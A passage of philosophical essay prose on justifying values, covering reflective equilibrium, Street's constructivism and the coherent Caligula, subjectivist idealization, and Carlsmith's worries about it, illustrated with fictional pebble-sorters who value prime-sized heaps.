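Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised a related problem for Goodman in 1980. Many people think that if a fair coin has come up heads five times running, tails is due. This is the *gambler's fallacy*; the chance of tails is still 1/2. Stich and Nisbett suspected that many people who make such inferences would, on reflection, also accept the rule behind them, and they quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook that taught the rule. These people's rule and inferences would fit together, so by Goodman's account the rule would be justified for them, which seems absurd.

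Wide equilibrium helps here because the gamblers could learn some probability theory or record what happens after each run of five heads, and either would probably upset their equilibrium. But they might do neither, or they might explain away the results. The reply also depends on the gamblers being able to test their rule by tossing coins, and a person with a bad moral rule may have no comparable record to consult.

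In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone whose considered judgments include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. This person is calm and well informed, and follows the method without a mistake. The belief will survive if it is firm enough and fits enough of the person's other judgments. Kelly and McGrath conclude that following the method faultlessly is not enough to make a belief reasonable.

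Critics often express this difficulty by calling the method too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that its conservatism depends on the weight given to faithfulness. That is true of the method in general, but lowering the weight does not remove the difficulty. The random killer could give his initial judgments very little weight and still settle on "kill at random", if that principle was simple and nothing else he believed counted against it.

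Kelly and McGrath propose that people should begin only with judgments they are justified in holding. Baumgaertner and Lassiter, who describe this proposal, claim that even justified starting points would not guarantee convergence. The proposal also faces the problem of the criterion, because we would need to know which judgments are justified before using the method meant to justify them. Huemer's appeal to what seems true doesn't help, since random killing seems right to the killer.

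Recent defenders such as Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. The American philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose work they develop, holds that the commitments people start with must have some credibility of their own, though they can lose it. If these commitments do have some credibility, coherence strengthens support that already exists, which answers Brandt's complaint. But this won't satisfy someone who doubts that moral judgments have any initial credibility.

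Freivogel accepts that the method will leave people with several different equilibria and thinks its defenders should embrace this. He adds, following Scanlon and the philosopher Folke Tersman, that people who discover that others have reached a very different equilibrium should treat this as a reason to re-examine their own. Most of us would want the random killer to do so, but whether he does depends on another of his own judgments, namely whether other people's disagreement is a reason for doubt.

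### A pebble-sorter in full equilibrium

Suppose the pebble-sorter from Biko's time reaches full equilibrium with "a heap is correct if and only if its number is prime" as her only principle. She has given up the heap of 91, and she can explain to Biko's followers what is wrong with it and work out the answer for heaps that nobody has built yet. If her descendants had kept her principle, they could have settled whether a heap of 1957 was correct by finding a divisor, and might have avoided a nuclear war. Her heaps will be better than before by her own standard.

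None of this gives her a reason to sort. Her seven judgments were about which heaps are correct, and the principle that fits them implies nothing about whether to build any. She could widen her equilibrium by adding the principle that only correct heaps are worth making for their own sake. This would fit well with her other judgments, for example that eating is worthwhile because it gives her the strength to sort, and that a life without sorting is wasted. But anyone who doubted that heaps matter would doubt those judgments too. Her reasons are now clearer and better organised, but they are reasons only for someone who already cares about heaps.

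Humans who reflect on why suffering matters are in much the same position, because they began with judgments that most pebble-sorters would reject. If the pebble-sorter met a human who was also in full equilibrium, neither could show that the other had missed a step. The pebble-sorter might take the disagreement seriously enough to recheck all her judgments for mistakes, but a heap of 7 would still seem correct to her, and she would still see no reason to leave it to help a child on the railway line.

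## Values justified by an agent's own reflection

A pebble-sorter and a human can each reflect until their own values are consistent and still disagree about what matters. Sharon Street thinks both could be fully justified even so. She uses evolution to argue against robust moral realism, and concludes that there is no standard outside all agents' values by which anyone could check them. On her view, internal justification is therefore the only kind anyone could have.

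### What follows from what an agent already values

Street calls her view *Humean constructivism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists deny that truths about what to do depend on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks all agents are committed to valuing humanity, but Street thinks no particular value follows from being an agent. On her view, if nothing you value favours easing someone's suffering, there is "no ground for saying that you nonetheless have a reason" to ease it (quoted by Kenneth Walden).

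More exactly, a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is a reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, explains this with one of Street's examples. Suppose a woman says that she must get to Rome at once, that flying is the only way, and that she has no reason to board a plane. Street thinks nobody could hold all three views at the same time with full awareness, because judging that you must reach a goal partly consists of seeing a reason to take the steps it requires.

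Suppose the woman doesn't know that flying is the only way to get to Rome. She sees no reason to board a plane, but she has one, because it follows from her view about Rome and the facts about transport. People can therefore be wrong about their own reasons, as Biko's followers were when they built heaps of 91.

Sometimes a person's judgments conflict when the facts are taken into account. Beth thinks she must eat a bowl of chilli and also that she must live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chilli contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says the judgment that is more deeply Beth's should take priority, and measures depth by how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how central it is to the rest of her values.

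Street claims to have reached all this by describing what it is to value something, without assuming anything about what people ought to do. The handout disputes this. Suppose Anna judges that *Ben* must get to Rome, and flying is the only way. From Anna's point of view Ben has a reason to board a plane, but it doesn't follow that he has one. So the step from "she has a reason from her point of view" to "she has a reason" needs a further premise even when Anna is judging her own case. Street replies that the question is about Anna's reasons, and that Anna should, in an important sense, be identified with her deepest values. But the claim that a person's reasons depend on who she is in this sense is itself a claim about reasons. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) also disputes the theory's supposed strengths, one of which is that it makes no such assumptions.

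The objection is a good one, and it means that Street's view also rests on an assumption about value, which a robust realist will reject. Street therefore needs to show that the alternatives are worse, and her case for that rests mainly on evolution.

Street relies on evolution again when critics say that her theory refutes itself. Suppose the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin reflects on everything he believes and still judges that torture is wrong whatever anyone's reflection supports. Street's theory then seems to make his judgment true, but if it is true, her theory is false. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), part of a series on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reports her answer that the judgment would not survive, because Dworkin would also have to reflect on her evolutionary argument. This answer is only as strong as that argument, and Enoch and Vavova have given realists reasonable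 replies to it.

### The coherent Caligula

The hardest case for Street is Allan Gibbard's *ideally coherent Caligula* (1990), a version of the Roman emperor who aims to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, his values don't conflict, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason to stop. Realists say he would be wrong to torture anyone, and Korsgaard would say he is already committed to valuing his victims' humanity. Street accepts that he has every reason to torture them.

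*Objectivity and Truth* lists four things she says to make this easier to accept. One is that hardly any real person could meet the conditions. The historical Caligula presumably had false beliefs and mixed feelings, so he may well have had reasons to stop. This is reassuring about actual tyrants, but the objection was about what would follow if someone did meet them.

Her second point is that the result would seem less strange if we could imagine such a creature in full detail. She takes the same approach to a man invented by Parfit, who cares about his pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he doesn't mind what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would happily schedule an agonising operation for next Tuesday. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences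 change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the appointment. Some of his apparent irrationality may then come from the conflict between his earlier and later selves. Chappell prefers a third interpretation, but the details matter for Caligula too. Readers who picture a human emperor may unconsciously give him a buried conscience or a wish for friends, and these would give him reasons for mercy that Gibbard's Caligula doesn't have.

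Street also points out that Caligula's reasons are not ours, so we can condemn him and would be entitled to stop him. On her view, our values give us excellent reasons to do so, but his values give him equally good reasons to resist us. We can call him cruel and dangerous even though he has not overlooked a reason.

Street accepts this because calling Caligula mistaken would require either a moral fact that holds whatever anyone values or an argument that binds every agent, and she thinks nobody has given good grounds for believing in either. People who mainly want to protect his victims lose little by agreeing with her, but anyone who wants it to be true that he ought to stop, whatever he cares about, has to give that up.

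The pebble-sorters are an easier case, since they wish nobody harm. A pebble-sorter whose values are coherent and who knows her arithmetic is fully justified by her own standards, and if Street is correct, there are no other standards to judge her by. Yudkowsky would still say that it is wrong for her to leave a child on a railway line, because he uses "right" to refer to our standard. Street would say that she has no reason to help, though she and Yudkowsky agree about the pebble-sorter's values and the facts.

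### Wanting what one would want if one knew more

Street tests a person's judgments against their other judgments. *Subjectivists* have a similar view but usually start from desires and likings. They think things are good for a person because that person wants them, which seems to imply that nobody can want the wrong thing. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be miserable together. He also describes a man who doesn't want pineapple because he has never tasted it, although he would love it.

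Most subjectivists deal with such cases by *idealization*, replacing a person's actual attitudes with the ones they would have after some improvement. On this view, I should value what I would value if I had full information and had thought carefully. Sidgwick suggested that the desirable is what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. With such a forecast, the woman would lose her desire for the marriage, so she is wrong about what is good for her, even though no value exists independently of her attitudes.

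The improved person may want different things for themselves than for the person they used to be. A lost tourist needs a map, but would not need one after learning every street in the city. *Ideal-advisor* theories are therefore based on what the informed version of the tourist would want the actual tourist to want. Peter Railton, who defended a theory of this kind in the 1980s, described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. If he knew this, he would want his uninformed self to want clear fluids.

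Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version in 2004, as a goal for a very powerful AI. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. Because this includes people's wishes about their own characters, a man who enjoys humiliating his colleagues but wishes he didn't would presumably lose the enjoyment. Yudkowsky also wanted to consider how people would develop if they had grown up further together, and he wanted the AI to act on humanity's collective wishes where they agreed. A machine that pebble-sorters built for themselves on this plan would presumably build heaps.

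### A watch that sets the time

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch asked what reason subjectivists could have to improve anyone's attitudes. It makes sense to clean a watch and replace its battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be correct even with a flat battery. Subjectivists say that our attitudes make things valuable, so they seem to have no more reason to correct those attitudes than the owner of such a watch would have to repair it.

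According to Sobel, Enoch considered three other reasons for idealizing. The first is that theories about informed desires give more plausible results than theories about actual ones. Enoch replied that people could adjust many theories to give plausible results, so this one needs something else in its favour. The second is that people do try to learn more before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thought they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth to discover. The third is that a subjectivist could admit this belief is false and propose keeping the practice without it. Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't work against this proposal. Sobel notes that several leading subjectivists, including Lewis and Railton, had presented their theories as proposals of this kind.

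Sobel's main reply is that the improved person does have an independent fact to get right, which is what the option would be like, and that this is not a fact about value. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester might have the taster rinse their mouth between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. The tester needs no opinion about which flavour the taster prefers or ought to prefer to take these precautions, which ensure that the taster is responding to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used earlier.

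Likewise, the woman wants the marriage she imagines, which differs from the one she would get. In one sense she does want to marry her sweetheart, but her desire isn't based on what the marriage would really be like. Someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good has an obvious reason to ask whether the person really wants it.

Sobel also rejects the suspicion that subjectivists idealize to get the answers they already believe in. Nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want, so idealizing would be a hard way to rig the result.

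Enoch thought that subjectivists should start from actual desires because the attraction of their view is that a person's good cannot be alien to that person. Sobel answers that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors who ask locals where to eat, for example, regard the preferences they form as their own. But people disown some of their actual desires, such as an addict's craving for a drug he wishes he didn't want. A theory that counted every actual desire would therefore sometimes give people a good that was alien to them.

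This answers Enoch's charge that subjectivists have no reason to idealize, but it supports only one kind of improvement: giving people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Even that may be impossible to do fully. Sobel himself argued in 1994 that nobody could have an accurate idea of all their possible first kisses at once, because after the first few they could no longer experience one as a person who had never been kissed.

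Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, adds that an improvement must not favour particular objects of desire in advance. But "count only what people want on Tuesdays" and "count only what they want on heroin" also meet this condition, so he requires that the improvement also help reveal what the person really cares about. Other subjectivists, such as Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin, try to avoid comparing a person's reactions to very different lives. They would judge each life separately by how strong the person's desires in it are and how far it satisfies them.

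Sobel begins his case for subjectivism with matters of taste. If someone fully familiar with both flannel and cotton pyjamas prefers flannel, that preference seems to give them a reason to buy flannel. He wants to extend this account to other reasons for action, but admits that morality will be the hardest part because moral requirements seem to bind people whatever they want. Full familiarity would not improve Caligula, who may know precisely what torture is like for his victims and want it for that reason. Nor would it change a pebble-sorter who knows exactly what a heap of 7 is like. She would also be surprised to hear heap sizes treated as a matter of taste, as most humans would be if kindness were treated that way.

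### Which changes are improvements?

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had long been attracted to idealization, described three problems with it, which he called circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Circularity arises because people are, as he put it, a jumbled mess of beliefs, feelings and habits, which idealization has to turn into a definite set of values. Many processes would do that, including brainwashing, so something has to determine which of them count as improvements.

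Suppose a novel turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would change her too. She now considers the book a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would say it had opened her eyes. Would her idealized self read it?

Carlsmith doubts that full information is as neutral an ideal as it sounds. A mind with full information would be nothing like a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him its ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. It says that the machines are computing something he can't understand, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. He can't tell whether this creature has seen something precious or has become an alien. Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved,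 because a person could know every fact and still not know how to weigh a simple principle against a strong feeling about a particular case.

The altruist could instead rely on her present opinions about what would improve her. But these may conflict, and they may be as mistaken as anything else she thinks. It is also unclear why they should have special authority. If a man wants his colleague to suffer and also wishes he didn't want this, he has two desires, and we still need a reason why the second should eliminate the first.

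That leaves the agent to choose an idealization process using the opinions she would have if she were idealized, which is circular, like choosing a voting system by using whichever system is best. Some of the resulting selves would at least approve of the process that produced them. But if someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would probably be grateful for being led to that cause. Good and bad processes can both produce selves who approve of them, so by the test of likelihoods this approval is very weak evidence that a process is good.

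One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested going in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking it. This is good advice for the early steps, since someone who is exhausted and under threat can be fairly sure that she would think better if she were rested and safe. But a person could approve every step and still end up somewhere she would have refused to go at the start, and the method does not determine whether she has learned something or drifted.

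### Two arguments in two orders

Carlsmith's second problem is that even one person, using one reasonable method, may not have a single set of idealized values. Suppose Nadia has £1,000 to divide between her brother, who is in debt, and a famine charity. At first she would give £500 to each. She will then hear two arguments. One is that loving someone means treating their needs as special, so a sister who weighed her brother against strangers wouldn't really love him. The other is that he is her brother by accident of birth, and accidents of birth don't make anyone's hunger matter less.

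Suppose each argument moves her by £300 unless she already leans the other way, in which case she finds it unconvincing. The table shows how much she would give her brother.

| | At first | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hears the argument from love first** | £500 | £800 | £800 |
| **Hears the argument from accident first** | £500 | £200 | £200 |

She hears the same arguments either way, and neither version of her makes a mistake by her own standards. More arguments of the same two kinds would move the first Nadia from £800 to £1,000 and the second from £200 to nothing, so the difference between them would grow from £600 to £1,000.

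With full information, Nadia would know that the other order leads to the opposite result. This might make her doubt her conclusion, but each version of her could also decide that the other had fallen for a clever argument. Averaging the two results gives £500, where she started, and she would still need a reason to take the average.

Not everyone is necessarily like Nadia. Carlsmith considers the hope that most reasonable methods would lead a person to roughly the same values, but he doesn't rely on it. He also suggests tolerating some vagueness. None of his plausible future selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about much else. After hearing both arguments once, both versions of Nadia would give at least £200 to her brother and £200 to the charity, and neither would burn the money. Idealization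 can therefore settle some questions, but it may not settle the ones that troubled her.

On this theory, the pebble-sorters would have more definite values than we do, and less trouble justifying their actions. Carlsmith remarks that a machine with the single goal of making paperclips would hardly need idealizing, since anyone could look up its goal and work out how to achieve it. Creatures who care only about prime heaps are in nearly the same position.

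### Choosing without a better self to consult

Carlsmith's third problem is passivity. People who accept the theory may treat their idealized selves as realists treat moral facts, as an authority that already has the answer. Suppose Nadia believes that she should do whatever she would do if she had full information, and then she gets full information. To learn what she should do, she now has to work out what she would do. But she would try to do what she should, so she is back at her original question. She will keep going round in this circle unless she decides something.

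A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the *Harry Potter* villain. Carlsmith thought the friend was forgetting that he could refuse to follow such a self. What a person would value under certain conditions is just another fact about the world, and the person can decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith recommends treating hypothetical selves as advisers. At some point a person has to choose which of them, if any, to listen to, and he thinks such choices partly create the person's values. He compares this to existentialism and admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one, like picking between identical tins of soup, though he notes that people aren't indifferent between the options.

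Albert would recognise this as the third branch of his trilemma, where people end the chain of reasons with a decision. It isn't quite what he called a dogma, because Carlsmith doesn't protect the choice from criticism and Nadia can change her mind later. But it is hard to see how the choice supports the values she chooses. If she settles on £800 because she already cares that much about her brother, she has an ordinary internal justification and the choice adds nothing to it. If nothing she already cares about favours £800 over £200, she could as easily have chosen £200, and her choice would then have supported that instead.

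Carlsmith therefore refuses the demand for a justification, at least one that would settle the matter for Nadia, because if values depend on people's attitudes and hers are not yet definite, there is no answer for her to find. It would be dishonest to pretend that her idealized self had one. This is useful advice for Nadia, who wants to know how to go on when reflection doesn't give her an answer.

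However, the person who asks for a justification is often someone other than the agent. One of Caligula's victims might ask why he should suffer for the emperor's pleasure, and "because I have chosen these values" would give him no reason to accept it. A pebble-sorter could say the same to the parents of the child on the railway line. Her answer would be honest, but it would give them no more reason to think that the heap was worth it.
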